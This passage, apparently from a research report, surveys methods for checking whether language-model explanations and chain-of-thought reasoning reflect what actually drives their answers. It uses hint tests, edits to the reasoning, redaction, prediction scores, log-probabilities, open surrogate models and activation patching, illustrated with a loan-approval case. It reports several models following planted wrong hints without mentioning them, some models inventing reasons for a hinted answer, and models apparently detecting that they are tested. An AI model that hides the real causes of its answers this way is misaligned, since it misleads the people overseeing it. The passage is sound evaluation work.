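Following hints and omitting them from the reasoning were separate tendencies. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but ranked in the middle for omitting them. GPT-5.5 omitted them most often but followed only a moderate number. Training may affect both tendencies. Dhoot and colleagues tested simple hints on successive training stages of OLMo-3, an open model. After fine-tuning on example responses, the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and noted the conflict with the hint, but still gave the hinted answer. After the next stage, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses, it followed fewer hints. But the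 share it followed without acknowledgement rose from 43% to 57%, and it often built an argument that led to the hinted answer. These results come from one model family, so the pattern may not hold for others.

All these results require access to the reasoning. Young searched for hint-related keywords in both the reasoning and the final answers, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. For gpt-oss-120b the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%, so an evaluator who saw only its answers would have found no mention of any hint. Young suggests that the models suppress acknowledgement of the hint in their answers, but the prompt only told them to select an answer, so they may have had no reason to explain it.

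A summary of the reasoning falls somewhere between the two. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, a different model writes the summaries that customers see. If a summary doesn't mention the hint, the summarising model may have left it out. This casts some doubt on the results for closed models in particular. If Dhoot and colleagues used the public APIs, GPT-5.5's score of +0.38 could partly reflect hints that its raw reasoning mentioned but the summary omitted.

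### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the reasoning

Hint tests check whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer, but they don't show whether the reasons it did write had any effect. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes between a route from the prompt to the answer that runs through the written reasoning and a shortcut that bypasses it. If the model uses only the shortcut, its reasoning can look sound and match the answer without affecting it. To learn whether the reasoning affected the answer, an evaluator has to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

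Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a model of 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tests. They made four kinds of change:

- They cut off the reasoning after each sentence and had the model answer from what remained.
- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, to check whether extra computation alone improved the answers.
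- They had a language model reword the reasoning, in case the exact phrasing carried hidden information.

In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The original reasoning multiplied the two percentages and reached the correct answer, 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning but not in the question, the model calculated 6% and chose a wrong option, 4.67%. It had evidently used the written steps.

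The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The dots brought no improvement and rewording the reasoning made little difference, so neither extra computation nor information hidden in the phrasing explained why reasoning helped this model.

An answer that stays the same after the reasoning is altered is hard to interpret. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that these tests assume the model needs its reasoning to answer correctly. On the easiest science questions, the model scored 96% with or without reasoning, so it could ignore corrupted reasoning and work from the question. The logic puzzles complicate this objection. Reasoning raised accuracy there by only about one percentage point, yet cutting it short often changed the answer. Lanham and colleagues also accept that reasoning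 written after the model has reached its answer can be faithful. A loan model might effectively settle on a refusal because of the income while processing the form, and then write "the income is too low". That sentence would be true even though deleting it would not change the decision.

A changed answer is stronger evidence, because it shows that the answer depended on the written text. Customers of the leading closed models can rarely run this experiment, because they would need to see the raw reasoning, replace it with an edited version, and have the model answer from that version without reasoning again. Lanham and colleagues also wrote the start of the model's final reply and read the probability of each option, though repeated sampling could be used instead of the probabilities.

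Anthropic's guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* used to recommend steering the model by writing the start of its reply. But Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list prefilling among the requests that can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October. According to the notes, Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a request changes anything that comes before the model's reasoning, and this now applies to every account. Customers also can't turn off reasoning on that model, so if they paste altered reasoning into the question, the model can reason afresh before answering. Anthropic also says several of its models may refuse requests to reproduce their internal reasoning in the reply.

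An evaluator could partly work around this with Claude Sonnet 5, which lets customers switch reasoning off. They could then ask for visible steps, edit them, and request the answer in a follow-up message, much as Lanham and colleagues did. But this tests the model without its hidden reasoning, so the results are a poor guide to how it behaves if the bank runs it with reasoning on.

| Test | What the evaluator needs | What remains if the API returns only a summary |
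|---|---|---|
| Adding a hint | Control of the input and some text that could mention the hint | The hint's effect on the answer; a missing mention is ambiguous |
| Cutting or corrupting the reasoning | The raw reasoning and a way to put back an edited version | Nothing |
| Replacing the reasoning with dots | A way to insert text in place of the reasoning | Nothing |
| Redacting the facts that an explanation cites | Control of the input and a visible explanation | The whole test |
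| Predicting answers from an explanation | Answers to related inputs and a visible explanation | The whole test |

### Three closed models on medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 through their official APIs, using 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. All three models are now more than a year old, but the study shows how much an outsider can do with text alone.

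The researchers called their first test causal ablation. The model answered a question and gave up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time in the question with "[REDACTED]" and ran the model again. Output-only access was enough because they edited the input, not the reasoning. The test checks a behavioural claim, that the facts the model cited affected its answer. It does not measure whether the written reasoning had any effect.

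Only about 10% of the redactions changed the answer, so Afolabi and colleagues conclude that most steps did not drive the predictions. But *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that redacting one step at a time can't distinguish an unnecessary step from a redundant one. If a patient's silver hair and pale skin both point to the same rare syndrome, the model can still reach the diagnosis when either is redacted. The same problem arose with the applicant who had a low income and a bad postcode. Each version of a question was also run only once, so some of the 10% may be due to chance.

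A second measure in the study is the damage rate minus the rescue rate. The damage rate is the share of redactions that turned a right answer wrong, among questions the model originally got right. The rescue rate is the share that turned a wrong answer right, among questions it originally got wrong. The difference was −0.28 for ChatGPT-5, −0.16 for Gemini and −0.04 for Claude, and only the first was clearly different from zero. Afolabi and colleagues take the negative values to mean that removing steps helped more often than it hurt. But accuracy fell by 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01 respectively in their own results, which contradicts this interpretation.

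ChatGPT-5 can score −0.28 with only a small drop in accuracy because the two rates have very different denominators. It got 92 questions right and 8 wrong, so a damage rate of about 5% and a rescue rate of about 33% would produce both results. The negative score is weak evidence of unfaithfulness because it depends on the eight questions that the model had already got wrong, where it was probably unsure of the answer.

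The test found almost no position bias. The correct answer was always option B in the worked examples, but the models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases. None of the explanations mentioned position. Because position had little effect, this omission isn't evidence for or against faithfulness.

The hint test gave much clearer results. Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" when B was wrong.

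| | Chose the wrong hinted answer | Drop in accuracy | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

The keyword search used to count mentions of the hint may have missed subtle ones. Even so, a doctor reading the ChatGPT-5 or Gemini explanations would have seen medical reasons for a wrong answer and no sign of the hint that had produced it. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint more often, but Claude followed it just as often as the other models did.

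### Explanations that someone can check

An evaluator can also ask for an explanation in a form that is easy to test. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) gives the example of a model that rejects a candidate for a software job. The evaluator asks the model to change at most five words of the CV so that it would accept the candidate, and the model replaces a biology degree with one in computer science. The evaluator then submits the edited CV in a new session. If the model accepts the candidate, the explanation passes. The test uses a new session because, in the old one, the request for an acceptable CV might itself lead the model to accept the candidate.

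The same check would work for the loan, with two calls and no access beyond text. A pass shows that the edit was enough to change the decision, but not that it was the smallest possible edit or that the original decision depended on that feature alone. A failure is less informative, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, because a different wording of the request might have produced a better explanation. Their results with older open models varied by task and by model. On film reviews, for instance, the most faithful explanations were edited reviews for Llama 2 and lists of important words for Mistral.

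Most explanations are looser than this. "The applicant's income is low for the amount requested" implies something about other applicants but doesn't spell out a test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how much such an explanation helps someone predict the model's other answers. They call the measure normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

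Suppose a predictor guesses 70% of the model's answers correctly without the explanations and 79% with them. The gain is 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 0.30. An increase from 90% to 93% would also give 0.30. A score of 1 means the explanations make every prediction correct, 0 means they don't help, and a negative score means they make the predictions less accurate.

The researchers turned seven datasets into yes-or-no questions about topics such as heart disease, income, employees leaving a company and moral dilemmas. They drew 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset. In the datasets of people and patients, the two questions in a pair differed in at most two features, and both came from real records, which avoids the odd combinations that artificial edits can produce. One of 18 models answered the first question and explained its answer. Five other models then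 predicted its answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it.

Explanations from all 18 models raised prediction accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gave NSG scores of 11.0% to 36.5%. The best explanations therefore corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The average score was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Scores were below 100% partly because nobody can perfectly predict a model that gives different answers to the same question. A predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have scored 77.8%, while the model's explanations scored 35.6%.

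Some explanations did much worse than the average. In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The figure was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. When the task was to judge a person's income, misleading explanations were more common if the two people differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues infer that most of these failures came from the difficulty of describing complicated criteria rather than from hidden social bias.

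The answers to one of the moral dilemmas do look like hidden bias. GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved and killed the men. The stated principle can't account for both choices. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Because each model answered each version only once, a careful evaluator would repeat both versions before attributing the difference to gender.

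### Whether models have inside knowledge of themselves

Mayne and colleagues checked whether another model's explanation would have helped the predictors as much as the model's own. They replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, and limited the comparison to the three best models in each family. Self-explanations scored higher in all five families, by 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 and 4.3 for GPT-5.

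They interpret this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states the general hypothesis that, with suitable prompting, a model can use internal information about itself that nobody could reliably recover from its behaviour. Some of the advantage might come from the model's access to its own chain of thought, but the Gemma 3 models also had an advantage, and they don't write a chain of thought before answering.

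Self-explanations have a real but small advantage. Explanations of GPT-5 models scored 35.9% when the models wrote them and 31.7% when outside models did. In every family, the outside models' explanations scored 88% to 95% as high as the self-explanations. A model that knew only the question and the answer could therefore provide most of what made the explanations useful. This fits the suspicion that self-explanations largely describe what a reasonable decision-maker would consider, which is often also what the model responds to.

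Other research is mixed. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that, after training, models explained themselves better than other models could explain them, even when the others were more capable. However, an explainer also did better the more it resembled the model it was explaining. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a study of judgements about language in which similarity between models accounted for most of the apparent self-knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reviews research in which models were no better at guessing their own temperature setting than at guessing another model's.

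*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines two experiments that seemed to show models reporting their internal states. In one, models learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well or better, so the task didn't require access to internal states. In the other, researchers altered a model's activations and asked whether it could detect the change. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they left the activations unaltered and used only the prompt to push the model towards a concept. Four open models frequently reported tampering there too, which suggests that they were detecting something unusual rather than the intervention.

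*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and draws a parallel with people. In experiments that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. For an outside evaluator, a model's account of itself is worth slightly more than another model's account of it, but not enough to accept without testing.

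### Consistency, prediction and cause

Parcalabescu and Frank object that such tests measure self-consistency and not faithfulness, and their objection applies to every test in this section that uses only inputs and outputs. They add that the answer and the explanation might not come from the same parameters. A model trained to hide its aims could give consistent explanations for the wrong reasons. Parcalabescu and Frank's alternative compares how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation. It comes a little closer to the model's workings, but they class it as a measure of consistency too.

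Later work supports part of their case. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) ranked models' explanations by two faithfulness metrics, one of them from Madsen and colleagues. The metrics could differ substantially in which explanations they ranked as most faithful, like the tests Parcalabescu and Frank compared.

Mayne and colleagues argue that users mostly want to know how the model will behave on similar inputs, and that a faithful explanation should help with that. This is a good reply for many users. A bank that wants to know which applicants the model will refuse next month has little use for a description of the model's activations, but a high NSG on its own applicants would be useful.

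An explanation can score well on NSG even if it names the wrong cause, because NSG measures prediction rather than causation. If the model refuses applicants by postcode, "low income" will still predict many of its decisions, and will fail only on pairs that differ in income alone or postcode alone. Mayne and colleagues chose real records because they make realistic comparisons, but real records also preserve the correlations that make a false explanation look good. Matton and colleagues' method of changing one concept at a time separates such causes better, though it sometimes creates unrealistic cases. An evaluator who wants to make a causal claim should include pairs that differ in a single feature, even if few real applicants resemble them.

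The objection is also weaker against negative results. Parcalabescu and Frank regard consistency as necessary for faithfulness. If GPT-5.2 reliably swerves when the genders change, its principle of not taking active measures is a false account of its behaviour, whatever happens inside the model. If a hint reliably changes an answer and the explanation doesn't mention the hint, the explanation omits a cause. Outsiders can establish both failures from text alone if they repeat the runs.

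If raising the stated income reverses the refusal, then income affected that decision, and the explanation was right about the model's behaviour. This result doesn't show which internal steps led to the decision. A good average score also doesn't rule out rare failures, and Mayne and colleagues say that NSG may not be enough where safety requires a worst-case guarantee. They also occasionally saw signs that models had detected they were being tested, which could make explanations look better in an evaluation than in ordinary use.

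ChatGPT-5 followed wrong hints on 74% of the medical questions and almost never mentioned them, so an explanation that leaves out the surname is very weak evidence that the surname had no effect. The regulator who suspects discrimination should therefore test the model with the surnames swapped, even if every explanation cites income.

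## What log-probabilities add, and explaining a closed model through an open one

Measuring the effect of a swapped surname by counting answers can take thousands of runs, because each answer is only one random sample. If the API returns the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", one reply gives the rate directly. Log-probabilities also reveal changes in rare answers. If a different surname raises the chance of approval from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, 100 runs of each version will probably contain no approvals, but the log-probabilities will show the tenfold increase.

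Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" and got slightly different log-probabilities each time. Providers process several customers' requests together and may send successive requests to different hardware, and both affect the arithmetic. Averaging a few readings is usually enough to handle this variation. With ten readings from each version of a model, and one token of output per reading, Chauvin and colleagues could detect a single extra step of fine-tuning in small open models. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that use only the sampled text.

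### One projection of the final state

When a transformer is about to choose a token, its computation ends in a list of numbers, z, which is its final internal state. The model also stores a list of the same length, u_t, for every token t in its vocabulary. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the token's score, z·u_t. The model then converts the scores into probabilities:

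P(t) = exp(z·u_t) / Σ_w exp(z·u_w)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, which can be 100,000 tokens, so an API customer who sees only a few probabilities can't calculate it. Taking logarithms gives log P(t) = z·u_t − log Σ_w exp(z·u_w). The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels when the evaluator subtracts the log-probability of another token, s:

log P(t) − log P(s) = z·(u_t − u_s)

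If t and s are the two possible answers, this difference is the log-odds. (If the evaluator pools several spellings of an answer, such as "yes" and "Yes", the identity is only approximate.)

Suppose the bank asks whether to refuse an application, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 and "no" 0.10. The log-odds are ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. The evaluator deletes the sentence about the applicant's part-time job, and the probabilities become 0.60 and 0.40, so the log-odds fall to 0.41. The sentence's attribution is 2.20 − 0.41 = 1.79. This equals ln 6, because deleting the sentence cut the odds of refusal by a factor of six, from 9:1 to 1.5:1.

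Log-odds exaggerate changes near certainty. Raising the probability of refusal from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31 to the log-odds, more than the whole effect of the deleted sentence, but it means only nine more refusals per thousand applicants. Converting the result back into probabilities makes the consequences for applicants easier to judge.

The formula also shows how little of the model the evaluator sees. The log-odds measure only how far z extends in one direction, u_t − u_s. If states had only three numbers and this direction were (1, −1, 0), the states (3, 1, 5) and (8, 6, −40) would both give log-odds of 2. Real states have thousands of numbers. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) deleted parts of prompts for open models and compared the resulting change in z with the direction u_t − u_s. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for parallel directions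 and 0 for perpendicular ones, was mostly near zero and never much above 0.4. Most of the change in z therefore had no effect on the choice between the two answers. Log-odds make a behavioural claim far more precise, but they don't show how the model arrived at z.

An API that returns 20 log-probabilities gives 19 such projections. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the top 20 were enough to predict, better than chance, many attributes of the input that the question wasn't about. On a loan application, they might reveal something about the postcode. That would not show that the postcode affected the decision, because a model can carry information it doesn't use.

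### Why providers restrict log-probabilities

Together, the u_t lists make up the model's final layer. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that log-probability access had leaked this layer from some commercial models, and OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make that harder. The layer is a small part of the model. An outsider could learn from it which direction separates "yes" from "no", but not how the model turned an application into a state that points towards "yes".

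*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) reports a similar leak but draws the opposite policy conclusion. It argues that the benefits of providing log-probabilities outweigh the harm to providers, partly because customers can use them to detect unannounced changes to a model. Providers have mostly restricted access to log-probabilities instead.

*Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) reports that APIs that still provide log-probabilities typically return only the top 5 or 20, on the assumption that this protects the model from copying. If a model is nearly certain of "yes", "no" may be missing from the list. The evaluator can still put an upper limit on the probability of "no", because all the probabilities add up to 1. If the listed tokens account for 0.9995, "no" has at most 0.0005. Ordinary settings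 can also prevent the API from returning log-probabilities. A customer who started the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* received them with reasoning switched off, but got an empty list after requiring the answer to follow a fixed format, which a bank would probably want.

### Faithfulness tests that use probabilities

The word-insertion test checks whether an explanation mentions an added word that changed the answer. A model can pass it by repeating the entire input as its explanation. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that the test also treats every effect as all or nothing. A word that raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can count as a cause, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% does not.

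Their replacement measures the effect of each inserted word by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the answers' probabilities. For the loan, this distance is ½(0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30. The faithfulness score is the correlation, over many insertions, between the distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Repeating the whole input no longer raises the score, because such an explanation mentions words with little effect as often as influential ones.

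The change reversed one of the older test's results. When an inserted word changed Llama 2 70B's answer, the explanation left out that word 24% of the time on common-sense questions and 29% of the time on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, so the common-sense explanations looked more faithful. But their correlation was only 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the other task. The common-sense explanations tended to repeat large parts of the question, so the mention of a word showed little about whether it had mattered.

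Most of this improvement came from the correlation, not the probabilities. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) tested 75 models and tried a version that kept the correlation but recorded only whether the answer changed. That version explained 92% of the variation in the probability-based score, while the original test explained 9%. An outsider with text alone can therefore get most of the benefit when scoring a model over thousands of insertions. But the study removed randomness by always choosing the most likely token, which customers of GPT-6 Astra can't do. Averages also don't help with an individual applicant. If the answer stays the same after one insertion, only the probabilities (or a lot of sampling) can show whether the inserted word had an effect.

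Log-probabilities help less when a model reasons before answering. Siegel and colleagues found that models which explained first were more confident in their answers, so fewer insertions had intermediate effects. Once a model has written "the income is too low", it may give "yes" a probability of 0.999. That probability applies to the answer after one chain of thought, and another run might produce a different one. To measure the total effect of a surname, the evaluator has to sample many chains of thought and average the results, so log-probabilities save much less work.

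With probabilities, researchers can also detect partial reliance on the reasoning. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, replaced one word in a model's reasoning with its opposite and measured how far the log-probability of the original answer fell. They tested the same questions in eight languages on four models, all of them open because the method requires log-probabilities. On questions that mainly required knowledge, the altered word affected 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. Their explanation is that a model can often recall the answer in English without the reasoning, but has less knowledge to draw on in Yoruba. This fits Lanham and colleagues' result that altered reasoning rarely changed answers to easy science questions. The Yoruba figure is less reliable, however, because only 35% of the Yoruba replies were usable, compared with 97% in English.

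A reasoning step can be important even if changing it lowers the log-probability only slightly. *LIFT* (2025) considers an evaluator who changes one step and keeps all the later ones. In Lanham and colleagues' television problem, changing 24% to 20% while leaving the final "7.2%" in place would let the model copy the old result, so the log-probability would barely move even though the model had used the 24% to calculate 7.2%. *LIFT* therefore also lets the model rewrite everything after the changed step. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, a measure based on removing the reasoning ranked two models in the wrong order. The model that more often acknowledged hints showed the smaller shift in its answers.

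Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, built a way to check tests of faithfulness. They gave one copy of a model the false claim that Rihanna is a researcher, and another copy the false claim that she is a lawyer. Both copies should deny that she is a singer, but for different reasons. When applied to the "researcher" copy, a good test should score the explanation that mentions research higher than the one that mentions law. Random guessing would pick the right explanation half the time.

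Scores based on probabilities beat yes-or-no scores in every comparison. For example, when the researchers replaced the reasoning with filler, the yes-or-no version picked the right explanation in 0.8% of the fact-checking pairs and the probability version in 82.4%. This gap is misleadingly large because a yes-or-no test often gives both explanations the same score, and the formula counts ties as failures. More precise measurements are useful, but they don't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. On another model, the same probability-based test scored only 28.0%, well below chance, and no test beat chance on every task and model.

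### Agreement between open and closed models

Log-probabilities don't reveal a closed model's internal steps, so researchers often study an open surrogate and hope that the closed model works the same way. Liu and colleagues judged the explanations they took from a surrogate by how well those explanations predicted answers. Chlenski and colleagues instead measured whether the same parts of the input affected both models.

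They used eleven models, running five open Qwen and Llama models themselves and reaching the other six through APIs. Three of those six were large Llama models with public weights, so only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite were closed. They could not include Claude or GPT-5, whose APIs don't return log-probabilities, so the results cover older models answering without a chain of thought.

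The main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each with a passage to read. For every prompt, the researchers recorded each model's log-odds, then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change. They compared models at three levels:

- Prediction fidelity is the agreement between two models' log-odds.
- Attribution fidelity is the agreement between the effects of deleting each sentence.
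- Mechanistic fidelity is the agreement between internal signals, such as attention, which only open models reveal.

The measure of agreement is the squared correlation, which ranges from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). Across all 55 pairs of models, the median was 0.72 for predictions and 0.45 for attributions. For pairs of one open and one API model, the medians were 0.67 and 0.40.

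An attribution fidelity of 0.45 is well above the 0.175 that remained after the researchers shuffled the attributions among comparable parts of the prompts, but far below the limit set by random variation between runs, which was at least 0.91 for every pair. When they deleted single words instead of sentences, attribution fidelity fell to 0.17, while prediction fidelity stayed at 0.72. This suggests that a surrogate may be a poor guide to the effect of a single word, such as a surname.

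### Why the gap depends on the correct answer

Much of the agreement between models' predictions comes from mixing questions whose correct answer is "true" with questions whose correct answer is "false", so it does not necessarily mean that models agree more on the answer than on the reasons for it. Suppose two models each give log-odds of 2 or 4 on the true questions and −2 or −4 on the false ones, with every combination equally common. Within each group, one model's log-odds do not help predict the other's, so the squared correlation is 0. With the groups combined, it is 0.81, because both models favor the correct answer.

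Attributions don't get the same boost. Each is a difference between two log-odds for the same question, so a constant tendency towards "true" or "false" cancels out. Chlenski and colleagues' figures change accordingly when they hold the correct answer fixed:

| BoolQ questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
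| Correct answer is "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The reversal in the last two rows arises partly because keeping only correct answers removes all the log-odds on the wrong side of zero, and a narrower range tends to lower a correlation. Attribution fidelity is steadier, staying around one half however the researchers divide the questions. Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate, because pairs that scored higher on it nearly always scored higher on attribution fidelity too.

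### Internal signals that match but don't explain

Attention weights determine how much a model takes from each earlier token. The open models had similar average attention, which researchers sometimes treat as a sign that two models work alike. The median agreement was 0.90, but one model's attention predicted another's attributions at only 0.002.

Part of the reason is that attention weights can't be negative, so they can't show whether a sentence pushes the answer towards "true" or "false". Predicting only the size of the effect, not its direction, raised the figure to 0.20, and to 0.14 for sentences in the passage. Deleting sentences, which needs no internal access to either model, was a much better guide. But Chlenski and colleagues did not test activation patching, so other internal findings may transfer better than attention does.

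### When the surrogate is right

The averages hide large differences between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5-14B with GPT-4o and ranked the prompts by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence in the passage. The sentence that most influenced Qwen also most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time in the top third of prompts and 47% of the time in the rest. Chance would give 29% in the top third, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question gave 63%. An evaluator can rank prompts this way without querying the closed model. Ranking by Qwen's confidence did not help.

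The surrogate was less useful for "false" answers. These often depend on something the passage leaves out, and deleting sentences can't reveal the effect of a missing fact. The surrogate also did poorly on the closed models' mistakes. When a closed model was wrong and Qwen was right, their most influential sentences matched only 40% to 49% of the time, even in the top third of prompts. When both gave the same wrong answer, the sentences matched 66% to 80% of the time. So if an auditor is investigating a wrongful refusal and the surrogate approves the applicant, the surrogate's explanation is weak evidence of why the closed model refused.

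Even models from the same developer can respond differently to the same change. On a harder reasoning test, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction fidelity of 0.84. But when the researchers replaced the general instructions at the start of the prompt, the resulting shifts in the two models had an agreement of only about 0.10.

### What a finding on an open model supports

Like Liu and colleagues' borrowed explanations, findings on a surrogate need testing on the closed model.

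| Finding on the open model | What it supports about the closed model | Test through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the income reverses the refusal | Income is a good feature to test early | Change the income and compare log-odds or refusal rates |
| Changing the surname has no effect | Almost nothing | Swap the surnames |
| Attention is concentrated on the income | Nothing about causes | Change the income |
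| An internal value for low income drives the refusal | A language model can work this way | Test the behaviour that this mechanism predicts |

Suppose researchers find an internal value in an open model that rises with both a low income and the words "part-time", and that pushes the answer towards refusal. If the closed model works the same way, adding "part-time" to an application should make it more likely to refuse. If careful tests find no such effect, that is good evidence that the closed model does not use the same mechanism on those applications. If the effect does appear, the closed model may work the same way, but a different mechanism could produce the same behaviour.

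Even the agreement on attributions is unknown for the strongest closed models, because they return no log-probabilities. An evaluator could estimate it by deleting sentences and counting how often the model gives each answer. The 0.40 agreement between open and API models comes from an earlier generation and may not hold for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

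## Causal claims that need intervention inside the model

Findings on an open surrogate might suggest that a closed model refuses poor applicants because of an internal value that rises when the stated income is low. API tests can count against this claim, but no number of them can confirm it. An example with two very small models shows what these tests can't establish.

### Two models that agree on everything an observer can record

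Let X be 1 if an application states a low income and 0 if it states a high one. Let Y be 1 if a model rejects the application and 0 if the model approves it. Each model computes an internal value, M.

- Model 1 sets M = X and then Y = M.
- Model 2 also sets M = X, but it computes Y directly from X, and nothing uses M.

Both models refuse every low-income applicant and approve everyone else, so the total effect of income is 1 in both. Someone who could read M would see the same values in both. Yet M causes the refusal only in Model 1. To reveal the difference, an evaluator has to give M a value that does not match the income:

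| Run | Model 1 (Y = M) | Model 2 (Y = X) |
|---|---|---|
| High income | M = 0, approves | M = 0, approves |
| Low income | M = 1, refuses | M = 1, refuses |
| High income, evaluator sets M to 1 | Refuses | Approves |
| Low income, evaluator sets M to 0 | Approves | Refuses |

Reading the weights would also distinguish the two models. In Model 1, the connection from M to Y has weight 1 and the connection from X to Y has weight 0. In Model 2, the weights are swapped.

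Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, gave a precise definition of the effect that passes through an intermediate value. The natural indirect effect is

NIE = E[Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))]

where Y(x, m) is the output for input x when the internal value is m, and M(x′) is the value that M would take if the input were x′. Let x be the high income and x′ the low one. The formula leaves the high income on the form and gives M the value it would have had for a low income. In Model 1 this is Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 1 − 0 = 1. In Model 2 it is 0 − 0 = 0. The natural direct effect, E[Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x))], changes the income and holds M at its old value. It is 0 in Model 1 and 1 in Model 2.

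Any method that uses only inputs and outputs must give the same answer for both models, so it is wrong about at least one of them. Log-probabilities don't help, because they are a more precise measurement of the same output.

Readings of M fail for a different reason. Pearl shows that, when nothing else influences both M and Y, an observer can calculate the indirect effect without intervening:

NIE = Σₘ E[Y | x, m] × [P(m | x′) − P(m | x)]

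For the two models, this requires the average output when X = 0 and M = 1. M always equals X, so no number of recorded runs would include that combination.

Internal values in real models are less tidy. The word "part-time" might raise M even when the stated income is high, and an observer could then collect the missing cases. But "part-time" might also affect the decision without going through M, and the observer would wrongly attribute that effect to M. Pearl's condition rules this out, but a language model rarely meets it, because the whole prompt can influence both M and the output.

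Outsiders can measure some direct and indirect effects because some intermediate values are in the text. Pearl's example of a direct effect is sex discrimination in hiring, where qualifications are the intermediate value to hold fixed. A US court held in 1996 that the question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex and everything else had been equal. In the loan case, the income and job are on the form, so a regulator can hold them fixed and swap the surname using an ordinary API. Outsiders can also change a written reasoning step, which is another intermediate value, if the API lets them edit it. Lanham and colleagues did this when they changed 24% to 20% in the television problem.

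### Activation patching, step by step

For values that never appear as text, the standard experiment is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one fact, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Pick the internal values to test, for example the output of one layer.
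3. Run the Louvre prompt and save those values.
4. Run the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite its values with the saved ones as the model computes.
5. Check how far the scores have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
6. Do the same for every other layer or component of interest.

In the loan example, the evaluator would save an internal value from the model's run on the low-income application and insert it into the run on the high-income one. If the model then refuses the loan, that value carries at least some of the effect of income.

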